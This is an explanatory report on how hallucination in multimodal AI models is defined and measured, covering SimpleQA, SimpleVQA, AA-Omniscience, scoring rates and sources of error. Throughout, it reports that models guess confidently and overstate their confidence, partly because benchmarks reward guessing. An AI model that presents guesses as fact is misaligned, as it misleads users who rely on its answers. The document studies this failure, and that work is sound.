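# Hallucination in knowledge-retrieval tasks for large multimodal models: how it is measured and why detailed answers raise its risk

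## What counts as a hallucination in an answer about an image

A large multimodal model is an AI model that takes images as well as text (some also take audio or video) and answers in text. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on models of this kind, so a user can upload a photo and ask a question about it. The answers sometimes contain hallucinations, written as fluently as the rest. A hallucination is a statement presented as fact that is false or that has no support in the image, in any sources supplied with the question, or in the world.

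Most of these models have the three parts described in *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024). An image encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers that represent its content. An interface converts these numbers into a form that the language model can take as input. The language model, trained on a very large body of text, then produces the words. A few models have no separate encoder. Fuyu-8B, for example, cuts the image into patches and passes each one to the language model through a single simple layer.

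Whatever its design, the model writes its answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It uses the picture, the question and the text so far to compute which token is likely to come next, adds one, and repeats. No step in this loop checks the text against the picture or an encyclopedia.

A model's stored knowledge (called "parametric knowledge" in most papers) is what it can recall from training without looking anything up. Some models can also use a search tool. "Retrieval" covers both ways of getting a fact, and they fail differently, so it matters which one a result is about.

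### Questions that a picture cannot answer alone

Describing a picture requires only the picture, but a knowledge-retrieval and integration task also requires outside facts. The model has to recognise something in the image, fetch facts about it and combine the two in one answer. To answer "Who designed this bridge?", for example, it must identify the bridge from the photo and then find a fact that the photo does not show. *Ground Then Rank* (2026) contrasts such questions with ordinary visual question answering, where the image and common sense usually suffice. *WikiVQABench* (Shbita, Li and Gentile, 2026) includes a photo of ruins with the question of which city hosts the temple. The answer is Byblos, a name that does not appear in the photo.

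Writing questions that require both seeing the image and outside knowledge takes some work. Shbita and colleagues had people check that each question called for outside knowledge. Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, checked that each question required the image. They replaced each image with a blank white canvas, asked the same question, and discarded every item that any of their four models still got right. They also removed yes/no and either-or questions, and the two steps together reduced the pool from 10,700 questions to 6,979. The image questions in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) are also meant to test the integration of seeing and stored knowledge, but they include chart reading and plain description, so a score on them measures something broader.

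### Five claims about a bridge

In this example, which uses invented bridges, a user uploads a photo of a green steel arch and asks what it is. The correct answer would be: "This is the Marrowick Bridge, which is painted green. It opened in 1931. Henrik Sall designed it, and it is 420 metres long." That answer makes five claims, meaning statements that someone could check separately. Another bridge, the Pellan Bridge, looks much the same, but it opened in 1958, was designed by Ilse Orme and is 610 metres long.

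| Claim | True of the pictured bridge | Possible mistake when the model recognises the bridge | Possible mistake when the model takes it for the Pellan Bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Marrowick Bridge | none | "Pellan Bridge": perceptual error |
| Colour | Green | "Red": perceptual error | "Red": perceptual error |
| Opening year | 1931 | "1937": knowledge error | "1958": knowledge error caused by misrecognition |
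| Designer | Henrik Sall | "Joan Tarrick": knowledge error | "Ilse Orme": knowledge error caused by misrecognition |
| Length | 420 metres | "480 metres": knowledge error | "610 metres": knowledge error caused by misrecognition |

A perceptual error is a statement that contradicts what the image shows. A knowledge error is a false statement about the world, such as a wrong date for a correctly recognised bridge. Misnaming the bridge is not purely a perceptual error, because linking a shape to a name also takes stored knowledge. This report still classes it as one, as does *KnowHal* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026), because the image determines which bridge it is.

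The year, designer and length in the last column are all true of the Pellan Bridge. The model recalled correct facts about the wrong object, so more stored facts about bridges would not have helped. This one recognition failure produced four false claims (the name and three facts), which a simple count would report as four errors.

Models make both kinds of error in real answers. When Vo and colleagues asked a model where a pictured palace complex was, it answered Beijing. The picture showed Mukden Palace in Shenyang, and a follow-up question showed that the model had mistaken it for the Forbidden City. In another of their examples, the model recognised a pale tussock moth but gave its native range as the east coast of North America, when the moth comes from Europe and Asia. In longer answers, a misrecognition can lead to further errors. Cheng and colleagues show a reply that assigned a butterfly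 of the genus *Racta* to the genus *Thymelicus*, then suggested two species common in Europe, although the pictured butterfly lives in South and Central America.

Other researchers classify these errors differently, which makes results harder to compare. *HalluScope* (2026) classifies knowledge errors as "reasoning-level" hallucination, along with faulty arithmetic and misread questions. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, do separate factual errors that come with a misdescribed image from those that come after a correct description, but they call them "intrinsic" and "extrinsic". In work on text-only models, these terms usually separate statements that contradict the input from statements that cannot be confirmed or refuted from the input.

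### False against what?

Judging whether a claim in an answer about an image is false means comparing it with the image, a source supplied with the question, or facts about the world.

Suppose the user also attaches a tourist leaflet that misprints the opening year of the Marrowick Bridge as 1913. The correct answer, 1931, then contradicts the leaflet, and an answer that repeats the leaflet is factually wrong. The photo doesn't show the opening year unless it happens to include a plaque. A photo can also differ from the current facts. If the town repainted the bridge grey a month after the user took the photo, "the bridge is green" matches the photo but is out of date.

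In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) argue that calling an answer a hallucination means little until the tester has stated what counts as the truth, what information the model had available, and which source takes precedence when two disagree. In their example, a model is given a passage that says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. Someone who studies summarisation might call that a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone who studies factual question answering might not, because it is true.

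Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) discuss similar cases for text-only models in *HalluLens*. In one, a supplied document claims that the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars. The user asks where they took place according to the document, and the model answers Paris. The answer is factually correct, but it is a hallucination because it contradicts the document. In the reverse case, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 says that the latest Summer Olympics were in Tokyo. That was false by the end of 2024, but they do not count it as a hallucination because it agrees with what the model learned. They use the term only for conflicts with the input or the training data and treat other errors as problems of factuality.

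The Tokyo answer counts as a hallucination under the broader definition used here. A wrong answer misleads the user whether or not the training data contained the same mistake. The narrower definition is also hard to apply, since outsiders can rarely inspect a model's training data. Bang and colleagues get around this by drawing questions from Wikipedia, which they assume most advanced models have trained on. This makes their test fairly close to checking answers against real-world facts.

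Definitions built for image description can misclassify correct answers to knowledge questions. *OmniHallu* (2026) counts an output as hallucinated if any claim in it contradicts the input or is not supported by it. This is sensible for "describe this picture", but applied literally to the bridge, it would make the correct opening year a hallucination, since nothing in the photo supports 1931. Claims that the picture cannot settle have to be checked against some other reference. Cheng and colleagues use a judge model, a language model that grades other models' answers, to check each reply against the image, common knowledge, and a list of facts written by people.

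Some claims cannot be confirmed or refuted with any available reference. Liu and colleagues give these a third label, "unknown", and do not count them as hallucinations. A test that counts every unsupported claim as false will give a higher hallucination rate for the same answers.

### Saying nothing, saying too little, saying nothing definite

An answer can disappoint without containing anything false, and a hallucination rate is only readable if these cases stay out of it.

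Abstention means declining to answer or admitting to not knowing. "I can't tell which bridge this is" is unhelpful, but it misleads nobody. Bang and colleagues point out that abstaining prevents hallucination without adding any knowledge, and a model that refused every question would have a hallucination rate of zero. The line between abstaining and being wrong is less clear in practice. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) audited 91 papers on text-only models with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. In their small survey of 24 first authors, 23 said that hallucination and expressed uncertainty should be kept apart, but only 4 said that their own work had done so.

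Hedged answers are difficult to classify. For example, "It may have opened in 1937" gives a wrong year but doesn't present it as fact. Kim and colleagues class such replies with abstentions. Liu and colleagues ask graders to keep the hedge when they extract claims from an answer, so that "likely true" does not become "true". A grader who drops the "may" will count a tentative wrong answer as a full hallucination.

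Omission is leaving out something that the answer should contain. If the reply about the Marrowick Bridge never mentions its length, it omits that fact but doesn't replace it with a false one. Omission is usually measured by coverage, the share of expected facts that the answer contains. Cheng and colleagues score coverage separately from contradiction, and their examples show why. One reply about a mural of the alphabet included all four of the facts marked as essential but still failed because it described the artist's name as white lettering inside the mural, when the name is in black below it. A single error can also count against a reply on both measures. Asked what a locomotive was and when it was introduced, a model identified it correctly but gave 1939 for the model line and 1945 for the individual engine, where the human-written list had 1949. The reply lost coverage for the missing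 year and was marked as contradicting the list for the years it gave.

Some answers are too vague to check. "The bridge reflects an important period in engineering" makes no factual claim that a checker can test, whereas "It opened between the world wars" makes a true claim that is less precise than "1931". *Cortex* (2026), in grading instructions written for short text-only questions, puts answers too vague to make a factual claim in the same class as refusals. It also lists "incomplete" answers as incorrect, so an omission can count as an error under that scheme even when every word of the reply is true.

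### From naming objects to checking facts

The first widely used tests checked only whether objects were in the picture. In *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018), Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues introduced CHAIR, which measures the share of objects mentioned in a caption that are not in the picture, for 80 everyday types of object. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023), Li, Du and colleagues introduced POPE, which replaces the caption with yes/no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?". Both remain in use. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) applies CHAIR to detailed descriptions, and *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) uses POPE. Neither test checks facts about an object, so a model could get the Marrowick Bridge's opening year, designer and length all wrong without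 scoring worse on either.

Facts need a different kind of test, and how hard they are to check depends mostly on the form of the answer. The question "In what year did this bridge open?" has one right answer, so a grader can compare the response with the correct year, 1931, and mark it correct, incorrect or not attempted. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) uses these three grades for short text-only questions with a single indisputable answer. *SimpleVQA* (2025) uses the same grades for questions about images, and adds simpler questions that ask only what the pictured thing is.

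An answer to "Tell me about this bridge" may contain five claims or fifty, including some that nobody listed in advance. The grader has to split the answer into separate claims, check each one against a reference, and turn the verdicts into a score, which can be done in more than one way. If one claim in five is false, the answer's factual precision, the share of its claims that are supported, is 80%. If the grader scores whole answers instead, the same answer is counted as containing a hallucination.

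## Measuring hallucination with short answers

The grades "correct", "incorrect" and "not attempted" come from SimpleQA, a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions with known answers) that Wei and colleagues built at OpenAI in 2024. It has 4,326 text-only questions, such as which US TV station first aired the Canadian reality series *To Serve and Protect*. The answer is KVOS-TV.

The question writers followed rules meant to make grading unambiguous. Each question needed a single answer that would not change over time, so they wrote "which city" rather than "where", and "what year" rather than "when". A second person answered every question without seeing the first answer, and the team dropped the question if the two answers disagreed. The questions also had to be hard, so the writers saw replies from four OpenAI models and could keep a question only if at least one reply was wrong. A SimpleQA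 score therefore measures performance on questions selected for difficulty, not on the questions people usually ask. After a third person answered 1,000 of the finished questions, Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% of the benchmark is faulty, often because a question is ambiguous or reputable sources disagree.

A judge model compares each reply with the reference answer. One question is which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup, and the reference answer is Wout Weghorst.

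- **Correct:** the reply contains the whole reference answer and does not contradict it.
- **Incorrect:** the reply contradicts the reference answer, even tentatively. A reply that names Weghorst and adds that Virgil van Dijk may have scored too is incorrect.
- **Not attempted:** the reply doesn't give the whole reference answer but doesn't contradict it either, as with "I don't know".

SimpleQA is therefore harder on hedges than Kim and colleagues, who class a tentative wrong answer with abstentions.

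Using three grades distinguishes a cautious model from one that guesses, but makes ranking harder. In the 2024 tests, GPT-4o got 38.2% of the questions right and 60.8% wrong, and left only 1% unattempted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got fewer right (28.9%) but far fewer wrong (36.1%), because it didn't attempt the other 35%. To rank models by a single number, Wei and colleagues used an F-score, the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. On this measure, GPT-4o scores 38.4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 35.0.

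The F-score has a loophole, which the OpenAI researcher Adam Kalai pointed out to Wei and colleagues. One more guess adds 1 to the fraction's denominator and, if it is right, 2 to the numerator. Guessing therefore raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is more than half the current F-score, so a 20% chance would be enough for GPT-4o. Wei and colleagues suggest an alternative score without this loophole, which deducts a fixed penalty for each wrong answer. With a penalty of one point, GPT-4o gets −22.6 per 100 questions and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets −7.2, which reverses their F-score ranking.

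### The same grades for questions about images

*SimpleVQA* has 2,025 questions about images, 1,013 in English and 1,012 in Chinese. It started from 8,360 question-answer pairs. Some came from five existing image benchmarks, and annotators collected images and facts for the rest through search engines and Wikipedia. GPT-4o rewrote the material as short questions with one answer each, and GPT-4 checked the result. Two people then reviewed every question against at least two web sources, and a third person settled disagreements. *SimpleVQA* excludes questions that all four test models answered correctly and images containing text that reveals the answer.

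Some questions in *SimpleVQA* need no outside knowledge, such as the sample questions about the colour of a bicycle with white handlebars and the position of a frisbee relative to a man. Questions about locations and buildings, which would include one about the Marrowick Bridge, make up 21.5% of the total. The mix matters because models do much better on some groups of questions than on others. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the strongest of the 18 models tested at release in early 2025, had an F-score of 64.4 on the attributes of objects, 44.3 on locations and buildings, and 33.9 on art and culture. Overall, it answered 52.8% of the questions correctly and 41.2% incorrectly, and did not attempt the other 6%. Across all 18 models, the share of wrong answers ranged from 39.5% to 59.3%, and every model declined fewer than a quarter of the questions.

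Eight models also received the questions without the pictures. None got much more than 10% right, so most of the questions depend on the image. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 91% of the questions and got 7% wrong, while Gemini 2.0 Flash declined only 32% and got 61% wrong.

In a further test on 569 harder questions, the makers told the models what the picture showed (for example, the name of a person whose birth year the question asked for) and then repeated the question. GPT-4o's share of correct answers rose from 56.2% to 61.7%, and InternVL2.5-78B-MPO's rose from 55.4% to 70%. Even with this help, none of the three multimodal models in the test answered more than 70% of the questions correctly.

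Scores have risen a good deal since. In June 2026 the top entry on LLM Stats, a website that collects benchmark results, was GLM-5V-Turbo from Zhipu AI with 78.2%. Kimi K2.5 from Moonshot AI had 71.2%, and the average of the ten listed models was 64%. The site doesn't separate wrong answers from declined ones. GLM-5V-Turbo could have answered the other 21.8% of questions wrongly or declined them all, so readers can't calculate a hallucination rate from these entries.

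Scores also depend on whether a model could look things up. *MM-DeepResearch* (2026) includes SimpleVQA among the benchmarks for models with search tools, and those scores reflect more than stored knowledge. A high score on SimpleVQA also does not carry over to other sets of images. The Decoder reports that on WorldVQA, a newer Moonshot AI benchmark that tests whether models recognise what is in a picture, the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 47.4% and Kimi K2.5 scored 46.3%. All the models tested were overconfident, stating high confidence even in wrong answers.

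### One set of answers, three hallucination rates

Suppose two models are asked the same 1,000 questions. Model A gets 680 right and 224 wrong, and declines 96. Model B gets 500 right and 20 wrong, and declines 480.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | 22.4% | 2% |
| Wrong answers as a share of attempted questions | 24.8% | 3.8% |
| Wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly | 70% | 4% |
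| Right minus wrong, per 100 questions | 45.6 | 48 |

Any of the three percentages could be called a "hallucination rate". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post that accompanied a research paper, uses wrong answers as a share of all questions. Subtracting the "correct given attempted" figure of Wei and colleagues from 100% gives wrong answers as a share of attempted questions. The testing company Artificial Analysis uses wrong answers as a share of the questions not answered correctly.

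The share of attempted answers that are wrong is the most useful figure for someone deciding whether to believe an answer. It is about one in four for model A and one in 26 for model B. The 70% figure covers only the questions that model A failed to answer correctly, and measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. It can't be a share of all answers, because model A answered 68% of the questions correctly.

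This last rate can also rise when a model learns more. If model A learned the answers to 90 of the 96 questions it had declined, it would have 770 right, 224 wrong and 6 declined. Its hallucination rate would rise from 70% to 97% with no additional errors. A model that got nothing right, gave 40 wrong answers and declined the other 960 questions would match model B's 4%. The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining when it doesn't know the right one, so it needs to be reported with accuracy.

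Which of the two models is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Model A has higher accuracy and a higher F-score (71.4 to 65.8). If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, model B scores slightly higher, but model A scores higher if the penalty is below about 0.88 points. With a penalty of nine points, which might suit medical or legal questions, model A scores −133.6 per 100 questions and model B scores 32.

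### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis publishes accuracy, a net score and a hallucination rate for current models on its benchmark AA-Omniscience. The benchmark measures what a model can recall and how readily the model declines to answer. All of its questions are text only, so it does not measure perceptual errors.

The benchmark began with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. As Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, explain, an automated system wrote them from authoritative sources. The models have no search tools, and the instructions tell them to answer only if confident, since declining is better than being wrong. People who use these models without such an instruction may well see more guessing. A judge model then assigns one of four grades. The additional one, "partially correct", is for answers that are accurate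 but not precise enough, such as "25" where the reference is 24.8. The two main measures are:

Net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) ÷ all questions

Hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The AA-Omniscience net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones and runs from −100 to 100. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. Grok 4 and GPT-5 (at its "high" setting) had the highest accuracy, 39% each, with hallucination rates of 64% and 81%. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the net score: a model that declined every question would get zero, which would have placed it fourth. The truthfulness score in CRAG-MM, a benchmark for image questions, also subtracts wrong answers from right ones.

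The current version is Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which dropped questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower on it than on the original. On 1 November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 11% and Command A+ with 14%. Artificial Analysis has released some of the questions, which developers could in principle train on, but across 86 models, scores averaged 0.2 points higher on the private questions than on the public ones.

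Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% of all questions correctly and had a net score of 46, so it must have answered about 22% incorrectly, which makes its hallucination rate roughly 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score and hallucination rate together imply that it answered about 59% correctly and 5% incorrectly. These two are real counterparts of models A and B. Gemini 4 Argon had a hallucination rate of only 4% but did not make the top three on net score, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

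Press coverage tends to treat these measures as the same. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) presented Gemini 4 Carbon as the model least likely to hallucinate because it had the highest net score, but Gemini 4 Argon had a lower hallucination rate. The hallucination rate can also rise much more than the share of questions answered wrongly. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that, on the earlier set of questions, Claude Fable 5.1 had a hallucination rate of 72.6%, up from 63.6% for its predecessor, Claude Fable 5. Accuracy also rose, from 65.4% to 67.2%, and the net scores were level. Wrong answers rose from about 22% to about 24% of all questions.

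A few of the answers behind the Claude entries, which Artificial Analysis labels "fallback", may come from a different model. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Claude Fable 5 in June, the fallback mechanism could send questions flagged for safety reasons to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in about 8% of tasks across Artificial Analysis's whole set of tests, mostly on science questions.

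### The incentive to guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models keep hallucinating partly because most tests reward it. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". An answer with probability p of being right earns p points on average, while declining earns 0, so answering is the better choice however small p is.

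A blind guess at a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Over 1,000 such questions, with one point for each correct answer and no penalty for errors, a model that always guesses will score about 2.7 points on average and make about 997 false statements. A model that always declines makes no false statements but scores zero, so it ranks lower. The calculation is the same when the question includes a picture. Search tools don't remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still raises the expected score when a search is inconclusive.

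Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in the test instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected score from giving it is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 90%, the penalty is nine points. A model that is 80% likely to be right should decline, because its expected score from answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point. One that is 95% likely to be right should answer, because its expected score is 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points. The one-point penalty in AA-Omniscience corresponds to a threshold of 50%, so answering still raises the expected score when the answer is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. Similar arithmetic applies to whether a longer answer should include a doubtful detail.

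The argument so far describes what an ideal test-taker would do. It explains the behavior of real models only if the important tests work this way and developers train their models to do well on them. The evidence for the first condition is good. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit.

There is less evidence that this has shaped real models. OpenAI compares two of its models on SimpleQA. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. A leaderboard based on accuracy would rank o4-mini first, although it made nearly three times as many errors. This shows that accuracy can mislead, but not that leaderboards made o4-mini guess, since the two models differ in many other ways. *Are Fake Citations a Form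 of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and the reward for guessing as causes of hallucination, but do not separate the two empirically.

Missing knowledge would cause errors even if every test were well designed. In the first stage of training, a model learns to imitate a large body of text, but no pattern in that text lets it work out an arbitrary fact such as a birthday. Kalai and colleagues calculate that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should be expected to give false answers about at least 20% of birthdays after this stage. They argue that later training could teach the model to decline to answer, but doesn't fully remove these errors because of how tests are scored.

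*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects the incentive argument. It claims that a language model only computes the next token, so it never chooses between answering and declining. On this view, incentives can change the style of the text, but the model still has to produce something. This describes the mechanism fairly but doesn't refute the incentive argument, because "I don't know" is also a sequence of tokens, and training can make it more or less likely, as the gap between 1% and 52% on SimpleQA suggests. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gives more direct evidence from text-only models. Its training method checked each output against retrieved documents and gave a pass-or-fail reward, and the resulting models declined short questions when they were uncertain.

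To decline at the right moments, a model also needs some internal signal of uncertainty. Wei and colleagues found such a signal by asking models the same question 100 times. The more often a model repeated an answer, the more likely it was to be right. But the models consistently overstated their confidence when asked to give it as a percentage.

Others accept the diagnosis but question the remedy. Kate Soule, who manages IBM's Granite models, told IBM's *Mixture of Experts* podcast that a model that says "I don't know" to everything is not very useful either. People also disagree about which tests should penalise guessing. Kalai and colleagues want confidence thresholds in mainstream benchmarks generally, including SWE-bench, which tests programming. In *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the article that announced the benchmark, Artificial Analysis says that a model should never make up facts, but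 that an attempt at writing code can be useful even if it might not work. That seems right where a failed attempt is easy to detect, as it often is with code that can be run, whereas a fluent paragraph gives the reader no sign that a date in it is wrong.

At least one widely used ranking has moved in the direction Kalai and colleagues wanted. The June 2026 version of Artificial Analysis's overall index gave 8% of its weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 4% to not hallucinating on it (Artificial Analysis, 2026). A model could therefore still gain more from knowing the answer than from declining to give one, but wrong guesses now lowered its score.

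### What short answers leave out

A short-answer grader checks only the fact that the question asked for. Wei and colleagues list as correct a reply that names Weghorst and adds the minutes in which he scored. The reference answer is only his name, so the grader has nothing to compare those minutes with. If the minutes were wrong, the reply would still meet the definition of "correct".

Real answers often include such additions. A model asked when the Marrowick Bridge opened might reply, "It opened in 1931. Joan Tarrick designed it, and it is 480 metres long." Under the SimpleQA rules, this answer is correct because it contains the right year and doesn't contradict it. But its other two claims are false, and none of the rates above would count those errors.

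The image benchmarks have the same limitation. *NoteVQA* (2026) observes that existing ones, including SimpleVQA, judge whether the answer as a whole is correct. Kalai and colleagues also score longer texts as whole answers in their theory, though they note that considering the number of errors in each would be more natural. Wei and colleagues leave open whether models that do well on short questions also write accurate long answers. One important difference is that the examiner picks the fact in a short test, whereas the model picks most of the facts in a longer answer and can either omit or include those it is unsure of.

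## Where errors enter: recognising, recalling, searching and combining

A short-answer test records a wrong opening year for the Marrowick Bridge as one error, whatever caused it. The model may have mistaken the bridge in the image for the Pellan Bridge, or recognised it but failed to recall the year. If it had a search tool, it may have found the wrong page, or found the right page and misreported it. The fix depends on the cause. A better search engine, for example, won't help a model that misreports what it finds.

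Suppose a user sends a photo of a bridge and asks when it opened. Researchers can isolate one step, such as recognising the bridge, by doing that step for the model and counting how many answers improve. In this case, they would supply the bridge's name.

### Seeing and knowing

The simplest test of this kind asks each question twice. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *VisualSimpleQA*, wrote 500 questions in two versions. One shows two ornate chairs and asks in which city their art style originated. The text-only version asks in which city the Rococo style originated (Paris). A model that gets only the text version right knows the fact but cannot get to it from the picture. Wang and colleagues measure the loss as a proportion:

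Relative degradation = (text-only accuracy − accuracy with the picture) ÷ text-only accuracy

GPT-4o answered 77.6% of the text-only questions correctly and 67.6% of those with pictures, a relative drop of 12.9%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 77.4% to 61.4%, and the open model Qwen2-VL-72B from 62% to 37%. When the question showed a picture instead of giving the name, Claude's refusals rose from 7.6% to 12.6%, but its wrong answers rose more, from 15% to 26%.

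Missing knowledge caused more of GPT-4o's failures than recognition did. It failed 22.4% of the questions even when they named the subject, and having to identify the subject from a picture raised the failure rate by another ten percentage points. Those results date from early 2025, and two papers from November 2026 attribute a much larger share of errors to recognition.

In *Find the Clue, Not the Scene*, Min, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested four fairly small models (9 to 30 billion parameters) that write out their reasoning before answering. The 1,257 questions came from ViQuAE, an older benchmark that asks for facts about things shown only in a picture. A judge model read each wrong answer and the reasoning behind it. In 76.3% of these wrong answers, the model had misidentified the pictured thing. When Min and colleagues replaced the picture with the name, the models got 84.9% of those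 questions right. Supplying the name therefore removed roughly two thirds of all the errors.

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *Beyond Entity Recognition*, giving 21 models their VC-VQA benchmark of 30,000 questions. The questions are of three types. Some pick out a person or thing by its appearance and ask for a fact, as in "Where was the woman in the red dress born?" Others pick it out by a fact and ask about its appearance. The rest ask about something visible only in another picture, such as what a person wore at a particular event. The models answered with the picture alone, then with the relevant names supplied, and then with the sentence or picture that contains the answer. The table gives the accuracy of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the highest overall score with the picture alone.

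| Type of question | Picture only | Names supplied | Evidence supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fact about something picked out by appearance | 60.2% | 88.4% | 89.9% |
| The appearance of something picked out by a fact | 54.1% | 93.2% | 93.4% |
| A detail visible only in another picture | 57.0% | 57.5% | 86.4% |

In the top row, the names added 28 points, and the sentence containing the answer added only 1.5 more. With the names, Gemini 3.1 Pro could nearly always recall the fact. Smaller models more often lacked the fact as well. On the same questions, Qwen3.5-9B rose from 34.7% to 68.6% with names and to 85% with evidence. Names hardly helped in the bottom row, because what someone wore on a given day can't be inferred from who they are.

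GPT-5.4 answered 23.8% of the top-row questions correctly without names and 77% with them. Refusals may explain part of this gap, along with poor recognition, because some of the pictures come from a collection of celebrity photographs and some developers train their models not to name people from their faces. Ma and colleagues report only accuracy, so their results don't separate refusals from wrong names.

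Li and colleagues' results on KnowHal point back towards missing knowledge. The benchmark asks eight questions about each of 1,800 entities, such as people, objects and organisations. Gemini 3 Flash named 92.6% of the entities correctly but answered only 79.2% of the ordinary knowledge questions correctly. Even if every misnamed entity led to a wrong fact, that would explain only 7.4 of the 20.8 points it lost, so in at least 64% of its errors it could name the entity and still got the fact wrong. GPT-5.2 named 59.9% of the entities and answered 43.3% of the knowledge questions correctly, so misrecognition could explain most of its errors.

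Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of questions. Li and colleagues deliberately picked entities that are easy to recognise, so the errors that remain are mainly errors of knowledge. A benchmark of similar-looking bridges would produce mainly recognition errors with the same models.

### Clues and descriptions

When a model fails to recognise something, it has often looked at the right part of the picture. In one example from Min and colleagues, a painting shows two bearded men in reddish robes. A model that described the scene in general terms mistook it for *The Two Doctors*. When its reasoning mentioned the keys beside one of the men, it recognised Saint Peter by this traditional attribute, and then Saint Paul.

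To test whether such clues make the difference, Min and colleagues chose questions that a model answered correctly in only some of eight attempts, so it could evidently recognise the thing at least some of the time. They took a failed attempt, stopped the reasoning just before its first wrong guess, inserted some text, and let the model carry on. Compared with inserting nothing, a distinctive clue raised the rate of correct answers by 13.3 points, and a further general description raised it by 2.1. When they inserted the text after the wrong guess, the clue still raised the rate by 7.2 points, but the description lowered it by 0.7.

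These clues were strong hints, so one might have expected a bigger gain. A model that had been given the correct answer proposed them, and Min and colleagues kept only those from which a model could name the thing without seeing the picture. Getting models to find clues for themselves helps less. Training that rewarded Qwen3.5-9B for mentioning such clues raised its average accuracy on three sets of knowledge questions from 50.3% to 51.9%. Many pictures offer no such clue. On WorldVQA, the same process of proposing and filtering clues found a usable one for only 30.4% of the questions.

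Still, the comparison with general descriptions gives a reason to doubt that a model will recognise more if it describes more. A paragraph about the river, the sky and the green paint would fit both the Marrowick and the Pellan Bridge, so it would not show which bridge was pictured.

### Recognising too late

A model can also name the bridge correctly, know the year, and still fail to recall it when the question comes with a picture. *Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 multimodal models for this failure. Most such models contain an existing language model, called the backbone, that was later connected to images. The researchers showed each multimodal model a picture from Wikipedia and asked what it was. They discarded the question if the model got the name wrong. Otherwise, the multimodal model answered a factual question about what the picture showed, and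 the backbone answered the same question with the name given in words. They repeated this until they had 1,000 usable questions for each multimodal model and its backbone.

Eleven of the 14 models recalled fewer facts than their backbones. LLaVA-1.5-13B answered 28% of questions correctly, against 44% for its backbone. The much larger Pixtral Large scored 56% and its backbone 68%. GPT-4o lost only four points (73% against 77%), two Gemma 3 models scored the same, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B did better than its backbone (53% against 49%). Five of the models, including GPT-4o, learned from images from the start and have no separate backbone, so the text scores used for comparison presumably come from the same model. With 1,000 questions, losses of 12 to 18 points are too large to be chance, though the smallest of the 11 losses, two points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, could be.

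Venhoff and colleagues attribute the loss to the order in which a model processes information. A language model passes its input through a stack of layers, and earlier research on text-only models found that the early layers do much of the factual recall. When the input includes the name "Marrowick Bridge", components of those layers called MLPs add related information, such as the year, to what the later layers receive.

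Developers of LLaVA-type models attach an image encoder to an already trained language model and give the combination relatively little further training. In the early layers, the encoder's output for a photo doesn't resemble the representation of any word. It comes to represent the Marrowick Bridge only around the middle layers, after the layers that would have supplied 1931. Venhoff and colleagues call this a two-hop problem, because the model has to form a representation of the entity before it can recall facts about it.

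The account was tested on five models. Three were LLaVA-type models with large losses, and the other two, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, had little or no loss.

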